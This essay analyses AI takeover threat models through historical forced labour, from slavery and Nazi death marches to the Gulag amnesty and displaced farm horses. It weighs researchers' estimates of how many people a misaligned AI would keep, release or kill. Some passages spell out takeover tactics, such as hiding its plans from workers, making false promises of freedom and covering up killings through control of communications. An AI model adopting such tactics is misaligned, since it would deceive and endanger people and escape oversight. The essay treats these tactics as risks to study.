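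*Old and broken now; no tongue can tell how much I suffer* (Doddington, 2023) describes how other owners sold old people, neglected them or found ways round the law. The number who died as a result is hard to estimate, because people lost their value to owners one at a time and at ages when many would have died anyway. Planters in Virginia and Jamaica also pointed to old people as proof of their own kindness, which was useful only because abolitionists were watching.

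### The camps in 1944 and 1945

In July 1944 the Red Army captured Majdanek, a concentration camp in Poland, before the SS could destroy it, and newspapers published what the soldiers had found. Over the following months the SS moved prisoners from other camps towards the middle of Germany. The SS still held more than 700,000 people in January 1945. The historian Daniel Blatman estimates that about 250,000 of them, more than a third, died before the war ended in May.

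The SS marched nearly 60,000 people out of Auschwitz and its subcamps in January 1945. Guards shot those who fell behind, and as many as 15,000 people died. The SS left behind about 7,000 prisoners, most of them too ill to walk.

The SS marched prisoners away from the advancing Allies partly to keep them from telling what they had seen. It also wanted to keep using them in weapons factories, and its leader, Heinrich Himmler, hoped to trade some of them as hostages. Guards killed prisoners for walking too slowly even though the SS still planned to put them back to work.

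The evacuation of Mittelbau-Dora killed about a fifth of the prisoners within weeks. During the worst winter in the tunnels, about 5 per cent had died each month. On 13 April 1945, guards and local Nazis locked more than a thousand prisoners, many of them from Dora's subcamps, in a barn at Gardelegen and set fire to it. American soldiers found the bodies two days later.

Most of the millions of foreign civilians in Germany survived. They lived on farms and in towns, under thousands of employers who had no orders to kill them and nothing to gain by it. Others were killed. In March 1945 Hans Kammler, the SS general who had overseen the tunnelling at Dora, had his men shoot 208 Polish and Soviet labourers near the town of Warstein because he thought the crowds of foreigners on the roads threatened order and the food supply.

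### The Gulag after Stalin

Stalin died on 5 March 1953. On 26 March his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, proposed an amnesty, and the newspapers printed the decree the next day. The state released about 1.5 million prisoners, 60 per cent of the total, over the next three months, according to Tikhonov's *The End of the Gulag*.

Tikhonov thinks three weeks was too short a time to plan the 1953 amnesty, and he found what looks like the plan in the archives. In 1951 S. S. Mamulov, a deputy minister, proposed moving 1.8 million prisoners out of the camps and into exile in remote regions, where they would have to work on the ministry's projects for less than free workers earned. This would have saved the state 8 billion roubles a year. The head of the Gulag objected that it would disrupt production and release repeat offenders, and the ministry rejected it. The people freed by the amnesty had committed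 almost the same mix of crimes as those on Mamulov's list. Theft of public property, for example, accounted for 35 per cent of his list and 33 per cent of those freed.

The officials' main complaint was financial. Tikhonov reports that Gulag documents consistently describe a system that cost more than it produced and turned petty offenders into professional criminals. According to Khlevnyuk's *The Scale, Structure and Trends of Development*, the ministry's building projects for 1953 would have cost 105 billion roubles, but it had been allotted only 13 billion. The new leaders cancelled many of these projects, which removed much of the prisoners' work.

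Machines had already started to replace prisoners. The ministry's building sites had 158 excavators in 1940 and 955 at the end of 1952, by which time machines did 88 per cent of the earth-moving. Khlevnyuk thinks this is one reason the ministry had begun to prefer skilled free workers. It had also begun letting some prisoners move about without guards.

The amnesty covered people with sentences of up to five years, pregnant women, men over 55, women over 50 and the incurably ill, among others, according to von Geldern's *Release of Prisoners from the GULAG*. Many of these people could do little work, so releasing them saved money as well as being humane. Gregory's *Lenin's Brain* records that more than a million political prisoners, nationalists and hardened criminals stayed in the camps, and many of them revolted. The uprisings of 1953 and 1954 helped persuade the government to shrink the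 camps further, according to Gulag History's *Dissidents*.

The Gulag had released prisoners before. *Amnesty 1945* (Alexopoulos, 2004) describes millions of people entering and leaving the camps under Stalin. The releases also did not follow a period of mass death. Just over a million prisoners had died in five years during the war, but official figures put deaths in the camps at under 1 per cent a year by the early 1950s. The camps may have kept that figure down by releasing people who were dying.

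But the Soviet state had once dealt with a surplus of prisoners very differently. It executed almost 700,000 people during the Great Terror of 1937 and 1938. According to Khlevnyuk, an important reason for so many death sentences was that the camps were in crisis and could not find work for hundreds of thousands more prisoners. Yet many of the dead were fit men with skills that the camps' projects lacked. Stalin wanted to destroy people he regarded as enemies, even if they were useful workers.

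### Killing, abandonment, release and better treatment

| Case | What changed | What the masters did | What else influenced them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet prisoners of war, 1942 | Labour ran short | Fed them a little better | Racial ideology |
| British Caribbean, 1807 | Planters could not buy replacements | Kept more infants alive and probably worked adults harder | Debt, and pressure from London |
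| Old and disabled people | They could no longer do field work | Gave them lighter work, neglected them, sold them or freed them without support | Laws against freeing them, and public opinion |
| German camps, 1944–45 | Enemy armies arrived | Marched prisoners away and killed many | Fear of witnesses, and hopes of trading hostages |
| Gulag, 1953 | Camps lost money and projects closed | Freed 60 per cent | Stalin's death, and then uprisings |

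When labour became more valuable, masters kept more people alive, but only as far as it suited them. Outcomes ranged from release to mass murder when labour lost its value, so economic need explains much less about those cases.

Releasing prisoners cost the Gulag's administrators little, because most could support themselves and the state still benefited from their work. Most of the prisoners it held back were people it feared. An owner who freed an elderly slave also saved money, but the slave might starve. The SS thought that any survivor might testify. Masters seem to have released people when doing so cost little and the people seemed harmless, but five cases are too few to support a stronger conclusion.

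In most of these cases, someone other than the people using forced labour ended it. The British government tried to improve the treatment of slaves after 1823, and *Amelioration*, an encyclopedia article, says that the relative failure of this effort pushed Parliament towards abolition. Ward adds that Parliament voted for abolition in 1833 partly to prevent another uprising like the one in Jamaica in 1831. The Union army ended slavery in the American South, and Allied soldiers opened the German camps. Only the Soviet leaders dismantled their own system, and only after Stalin, who built it, had died.

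### Where the analogy breaks down

An AI that wanted workers and felt no racial hatred would have fed the Soviet prisoners of 1941 from the start, so in that respect history is probably too pessimistic a guide to how an AI would treat workers. But Caribbean planters worked enslaved people to death without needing hatred as a motive.

An AI might also lack the sympathy that restrained some human masters. A few owners freed healthy people in their wills, at a cost to their heirs, and the owner of the Mesopotamia plantation stopped buying slaves because the trade disgusted him. An AI with no such feelings would treat workers worse than the kindest masters did and better than the cruellest did.

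Cheap supervision would probably prolong forced labour. The Gulag used tens of thousands of able-bodied guards and was still so short of them that it let some prisoners move about without escorts. If cameras and software had watched the prisoners, the camps would have lost less money and their administrators would have had less reason to close them. But there would also be fewer human guards to beat or shoot workers on their own initiative.

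Rebels in Jamaica could influence a Parliament that was able to overrule their owners. Release would be less likely under an AI that ruled everywhere, because with no rivals or courts, people would have no one to appeal to. But the AI would also have no reason to fear witnesses, and that fear was one of the SS's motives for emptying the camps. It might still fear sabotage by people who knew its power stations and chip factories.

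No human master ever had a complete substitute for human work; among past workers, only horses have faced one. The excavators that replaced Gulag prisoners needed drivers, and freed people in the Caribbean went on to grow crops that others bought. Released workers were still useful to society, which made it easier for the people in charge to let them go. Once robots could do everything, an AI would lose that reason to release people, though it would also lose its reason to hold them.

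An AI would also know from the start that its need for the workers was temporary. It would therefore have no economic reason to care for children or long-term health, and it would have time to plan either an orderly release or a massacre. Either would probably go more smoothly than the improvised killing of 1945. Workers who knew when they would stop being needed would have good reason to resist before then, so the AI would have a strong incentive to keep the date secret or to promise them freedom, whether or not it meant to keep its word.

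## Arguments about whether humans would be kept once robots suffice

Once robots could do all the work, an AI's treatment of people would depend on how many resources they used, how much of a threat it considered them, and whether its goals gave even slight weight to their welfare.

### When a worker stops being worth the food

Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that at her supremacy threshold, people are no longer worth the overhead of dealing with them or the cost of their food. Because AI production draws on a very wide range of skills, she thinks machines that had reached supremacy in it would beat people at practically any physical task with a checkable result, from mining ore to sending something into space.

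Supremacy describes a whole sector, but an AI could apply the same test to each worker. It would keep a worker purely for labour only while

value of the worker's output > subsistence cost + supervision cost

The price of robots limits the value of a person's work, because an employer gains nothing by paying more for the work than it would cost to have a robot do it. If a robot costs *C* a year to use and does the work of *k* people, one person's work is worth at most *C*/*k* a year.

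The compelled labourer in the earlier example produces $54,000 a year and needs $10,000 of food, shelter and care, and each guard costs $60,000. Suppose one robot can do the work of three such labourers. While robots are scarce, sending one to dig takes it away from valuable work, such as building more robots, so *C* is high. *C* falls as factories make more robots.

| Yearly cost of using a robot | Most the labourer's work is worth | Left over with 30 workers per guard | Left over with 3 workers per guard |
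|---|---|---|---|
| $162,000 | $54,000 | $42,000 | $24,000 |
| $90,000 | $30,000 | $18,000 | $0 |
| $36,000 | $12,000 | $0 | −$18,000 |
| $15,000 | $5,000 | −$7,000 | −$25,000 |

A $100,000 robot that lasts five years and uses $10,000 of power and repairs a year costs $30,000 a year. At that price, the labourer's work is worth $10,000 a year, which covers food but no share of a guard's cost. Cheap surveillance would keep the labourer worth having for longer, but once a robot cost less than $30,000 a year, the labourer's work would be worth less than the food, even if surveillance were free.

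A chip technician's value would fall much more suddenly. The technician would stay valuable until a robot could do the job, however cheap other robots were. If ordinary robots were already cheap by then, the technician's work could go from indispensable to worth less than the cost of feeding them within months.

### Comparative advantage and working horses

Economists have a standard reason to doubt that anyone ever becomes completely useless. Suppose that in an hour a robot can dig 100 tonnes of ore or assemble 10 gearboxes, while a person can dig 10 tonnes or assemble a tenth of a gearbox. The robot is better at both jobs. But if the person digs for an hour, the robot saves six minutes of digging, enough time to assemble one more gearbox. The person could have assembled only a tenth of a gearbox in that hour, so both sides could gain from a trade. The person has a *comparative advantage*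 in digging.

Comparative advantage guarantees that some trade is worthwhile, but not that the wage will cover the labourer's upkeep. If a robot digs ten times as fast as a person, an hour of the person's digging is worth at most six minutes of the robot's time. If the robot costs $2 an hour, the person earns at most 20 cents an hour, or $2 for a ten-hour day. The labourer's food, shelter and care cost about $27 a day. The theory also assumes that both traders already exist and leaves out the cost of keeping them alive.

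The same limit applies to Thompson's argument that an AI would leave zinc mining to people. Once the AI could build simple mining robots with few resources, mining would no longer divert much capacity from other work.

This happened to horses in the United States. According to USDA's *Horses and Mules*, a table from the farm census, the country's farms had 25.2 million horses and mules in 1920 and 2.9 million in 1959, a fall of 88 per cent. The number peaked at about 26.5 million in 1915, according to *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007).

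Tractors replaced many of the horses and mules on American farms. There was one tractor for every four farms in 1940 and about one per farm by 1956, according to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba 1959). A 1943 study in the South had found that using a tractor instead of mules cut operating costs by up to half for some jobs. Horses still had some uses. Farmers with a few acres of cotton or tobacco often could not afford a tractor, and in 1956 horse-drawn planters still sowed about 12 per cent of the land that farmers planted with corn and cotton planters. But two-thirds of the farms that worked their horses at all did so on fewer than ten days that year, though the horses needed feeding every day.

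Csorba also records that in 1940 federally inspected slaughterhouses killed only 6 per cent as many horses and mules as disappeared from farms. Most of the early decline therefore probably came from owners breeding fewer animals than died. Between 1948 and 1958 the slaughter ratio averaged about 40 per cent, and most of the meat became dog and cat food.

Unlike horses, human workers can farm for themselves, understand what is about to happen and fight back. They would also have much less time than horses did. Horse numbers fell over four decades, which left room for a gradual decline in births. If the number of robots doubled every year, people could lose their value as workers within about five years.

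### Why patience stops protecting people

Thompson's patient ruler taxes people moderately so that they will produce more next year. In the earlier example, seizing everything yields 100 at once and 10 a year afterwards, while the tax yields 40 a year. The AI chooses the tax only if it gives next year at least two-thirds of the weight it gives this year.

As robots get cheaper, the tax and the later takings shrink with the value of human output. The initial seizure shrinks less because it includes land, metals and power stations. If the tax falls to 4 and the later takings to 1, the AI holds back only if it gives next year at least 97 per cent of the weight it gives this year. If both fall to zero, it would have to give the two years equal weight. No AI in Thompson's model would then hold back, however patient, because next year always counts for less in the model.

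Thompson accepts that a self-sufficient AI might not be interested in human output. He thinks it would then have little reason to steal, but might still harm people through side effects such as pollution. He argues that people could pay it to stop, and that they would be more willing to pay the worse the harm was. But however willing they were, they may have nothing to pay with. By assumption the AI doesn't need what people make, and it could take anything else they owned that it wanted.

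### Trading with ants

Sceptics of trade between humans and a superintelligence often say that humans don't trade with ants. One response is that the main obstacle is language, because humans can't tell ants what to do or promise them sugar for doing it. By a rough calculation, a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. They could probably clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5 a day, while a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour. Ants could also clear out pipes or inspect the foundations of a house.

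An AI could talk to people, so the comparison with ants is misleading on this point. An AI could become far more powerful than people before it could do every job, so people might go on doing odd jobs for it. Even somebody with no useful skills could agree to move out of the way of a factory, which might take the AI fewer resources than killing them. But some people would refuse and turn to sabotage, and if enough did, the AI might stop making such offers.

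The argument only works while people can do some work at least as cheaply as machines. Ants that could talk would be useful to humans because they fit into pipes, but they would lose that work if somebody invented a cheaper pipe-cleaning robot. An AI could also change people to suit it, just as humans who wanted more from wolves bred them into dogs instead of negotiating with them.

### How little it would cost to spare people

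The best argument that people would survive holds even if they are no longer useful. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that keeping people alive would take a tiny share of the resources available to an AI with the whole universe to expand into.

Greenblatt agrees that an AI with all the power and no motive to keep people alive would end up killing them, probably as a side effect of industrial growth, which might, for example, boil the oceans with waste heat. But he estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay this growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The delay matters because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. If, for illustration, an AI lost its resources evenly over ten billion years, it would lose one part in 120 billion to a month's delay.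 Greenblatt puts the actual loss at well under a billionth of everything the AI could eventually use.

If keeping people alive would delay an AI by only a month, it would need to care about them only very slightly to do it. It might keep them alive because of preferences it acquired in training, or because it expected somebody else, such as an alien civilisation, to reward it. A patient AI would hardly mind the delay, so patience helps people here, unlike in Thompson's model.

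Slight concern could still fail to save people. Greenblatt gives three reasons:

- The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay cost it more than a millionth of what it valued.
- Several AIs might be racing each other and unable to agree to slow down.
- The AI might never get round to it, as organisations often fail to do small, cheap things that have nothing to do with their main business.

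An AI that cared slightly about humans might still provide very little for them. Greenblatt imagines it destroying the natural world while people live in a shelter. It might instead scan their brains and run the minds on computers, which could take as little as a trillionth of its resources. He thinks preserving the Earth would take more than either option, but still less than a billionth.

He also remarks that killing fewer people might help the AI keep human allies for some transitional period. This matters more for forced labour, because an AI that still needed human engineers would have this reason to restrain itself even if it cared nothing for them.

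### What an indifferent AI would do

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI completely indifferent to people would not leave them alone.

His first answer is energy. He recalls, without having checked it for years, that burning the living matter on a square metre yields about ten times the energy in a day's sunlight on that area. An AI that used up the sun, or enclosed it to collect its light, would also freeze the Earth. Space contains far more energy than the Earth, but the AI could take both.

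He also thinks that people who have built one superintelligence might build another, and that killing them would be easier than monitoring everyone forever and designing every machine to survive whatever they came up with next. In his view, the AI would have no reason to trade with humans once it could rearrange their atoms into something more useful. Soares points out that horses are still around today because some people like them. Kilby's figures support him. American horse numbers recovered from their low point in the 1950s, and an industry survey counted 9.2 million in 2003, most of them kept for recreation or companionship.

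In the comments on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objects that Soares does not compare quantities. Christiano thinks an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and people willingly spend more than that on protecting the environment or honouring gods they don't believe in. He calls the energy in living things a rounding error compared with what a month's delay would lose. Soares estimates that energy at about ten days of sunlight, which is consistent with this.

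Christiano nevertheless puts the chance that a takeover kills billions at about 50 per cent. He worries more about AIs fighting each other, because a few days' lead could decide a war even if it made no difference to civilisation as a whole. He also worries about weak AIs that kill people to make their threats believable, and about AIs that dislike humans or want to use the Earth for something else.

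Soares replies that his essay covers only an AI that is completely indifferent to humans, and that he is not confident everyone would die if the AI cared a little. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but he expects such an AI to build an improved imitation of them, which he does not count as survival. He thinks making an AI care about actual people is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

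This disagreement is mostly about AI psychology, and neither history nor economics can settle it. Soares expects a powerful AI to satisfy its preferences so thoroughly that a vague liking for people would turn into something else. Christiano expects most minds to be messier than that, with many small preferences that take few resources to satisfy. Today's models are trained on human writing, which makes some slight concern for people more plausible. But they are much weaker than the systems in question, and Soares's argument is about what happens to such concern when an AI becomes very capable.

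### How far apart the estimates are

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, about 50 per cent of people alive at the time would die on average, with a 25 per cent chance of literal human extinction within 300 years. He counts changing someone's personality without consent as death if the result is effectively a different person, so an AI that rewired its workers to make them obedient would add to his total.

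He builds the figures up from separate causes:

- He thinks it about 85 per cent likely that the AI would be at least slightly motivated to keep people alive, and about 20 per cent likely that slight concern would not be enough. That leaves roughly a 70 per cent chance that the concern exists and works.
- Industrial expansion has a 25 per cent chance of killing a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance of killing everyone.
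- An active wish to kill people adds an 8 per cent chance of many deaths, half of it a chance of extinction.
- If expansion does not kill everyone, the takeover itself kills about a quarter of people on average.

He estimates that extinction occurs in 25 per cent of cases and that about 35 per cent of people die in the rest, so the expected share of people who die is about 51 per cent (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35).

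The result depends heavily on the first of these figures. A commenter on the notes put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Using 10 per cent instead of 85 would lower the chance that slight concern saves people from roughly 70 per cent to 8 per cent. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and speculative. He has also revised a related estimate. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he first gave a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and later lowered it to about 20 per cent.

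Another reader who answered Greenblatt estimated that an AI takeover would kill about 89 per cent of people in expectation. The reader gave a 29 per cent chance that everyone dies or a tiny remnant lives in zoo-like conditions, an 8 per cent chance of something in between, and a 63 per cent chance that AI kills fewer than 1 per cent of people. If half of humanity died in the middle cases, expected deaths would be about 33 per cent. That matches the 89 per cent only if takeovers happen in about 37 per cent of futures, so most of the 63 per cent must be futures without a takeover.

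The reader argues partly that people who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight desperately, so an AI that spared them would have to put up with a dangerous enemy or wipe it out. Hospitals, power grids and armies also tend to protect people until those systems fail, and then deaths rise quickly. Partial extermination would therefore be unlikely, much as fatal airliner crashes tend to kill either everyone on board or only a few. The reader also doubts that a rogue AI would carefully weigh human lives against future galaxies, since present models often misbehave by adopting strange or malicious personas.

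The airliner comparison is weak for an AI that needed workers, because nobody chooses how many passengers survive a crash, whereas an AI that needed 30 million people could try to keep about that many. But 30 million is only 0.4 per cent of humanity, so if the AI killed everyone else, the outcome would belong with the worst of the reader's cases.

### Most people would be surplus from the start

In a debate with Lee, Cotra suggested watching for milestones that come before AI self-sufficiency, such as how many people a given population of AIs needs and whether those people must be experts or only follow directions.

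The AI would need only a small share of the people alive. Thirty million workers are about one person in 270. If each relied on three others for food, medicine and other needs, the AI would have a reason to look after 120 million people, which is still less than 2 per cent of humanity. Under the keep-or-discard rule, everyone else would be surplus from the day of the takeover, years before the last worker was.

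The number of workers needed would then fall slowly at first. In the earlier example, an AI starts with 1 million robots, each able to replace three people, and the number doubles every year. People would hold 27 million of the 30 million jobs at the takeover, 24 million a year later, 18 million after two years and 6 million after three. Half the jobs would disappear in the final year, leaving only the few that robots still couldn't do. Workers who judged their prospects by the first two years could easily think they had much longer.

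An AI that still needed human workers would have a reason to treat displaced workers decently, or at least to hide what happened to them. If it killed 3 million displaced miners in the first year, the 24 million people still working would expect the same and have good reason to stop work or wreck the machines. An AI that ran the phone network could perhaps convince them that the miners had retired comfortably. Its reason to treat the miners decently would last only as long as it needed human cooperation, so they would be protected for only a few years.

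Expertise would also affect which people the AI no longer needed. The AI would have to protect people with skills it had not yet learned, and probably their families too, because a technician whose children had starved would be unlikely to keep doing repairs.

### Release, neglect, a reserve or killing

If the AI released its workers, it would no longer have to guard or feed them. In the past, masters tended to free people when they lost little by it and the people seemed harmless, and under camera surveillance almost anyone could seem harmless. But billions of people could not feed themselves by farming without fertiliser, fuel and electricity from industries that the AI would control. For them to survive, it would have to leave them a working part of the economy as well as free them.

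Without that, release would turn into neglect. An indifferent AI might never decide to kill anyone, but it would stop sending diesel to farms because its factories needed it more. How many people died would depend on how quickly it took over land, power and water. Neglect did little harm to some American horses in the 1950s, because pasture was cheap and their owners had no better use for it. Csorba reports that about 15 per cent of farm horses and mules in 1956 did no farm work or were only for riding. In a rapidly growing robot economy, the AI would have a better use for the pasture.

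The AI might also keep some people in reserve in case its machines failed. Keeping a million people at the labourer's $12,000 a year each would cost $12 billion a year. If the robot economy produced $100 trillion a year, the reserve would pay for itself if it prevented the loss of a year's output more often than once in about 8,000 years. That would be cheap insurance against, for example, a faulty software update that stopped every robot at once. But the AI could instead store robots of several different designs, which wouldn't need food or forget their training. The case for a human reserve is therefore strongest just after robots become sufficient, and even then it would save only a small fraction of humanity.

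The remaining reason to kill people is that they might be dangerous. Soares fears that people would build a rival superintelligence. Another commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* replied that several AI police officers for every human would not take many more resources than feeding that human. An AI that had run a forced labour system would already have much of this surveillance, so policing people would take even less.

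The danger people posed to the AI would also change over time. With 10 million robots, the AI in the example could do without human workers, but people would outnumber its robots by about 800 to one. Reaching one robot per person would take nearly ten more doublings, or about ten years at one doubling a year. An AI that took power by stealth, or that had relied on human soldiers and police, might have the most to fear from people during those years. But just after its robots became sufficient, it would still get most of its output from human workers, which would give it a reason to spare them. Everyone else's survival would depend on the AI caring about them slightly or finding them easy to watch.
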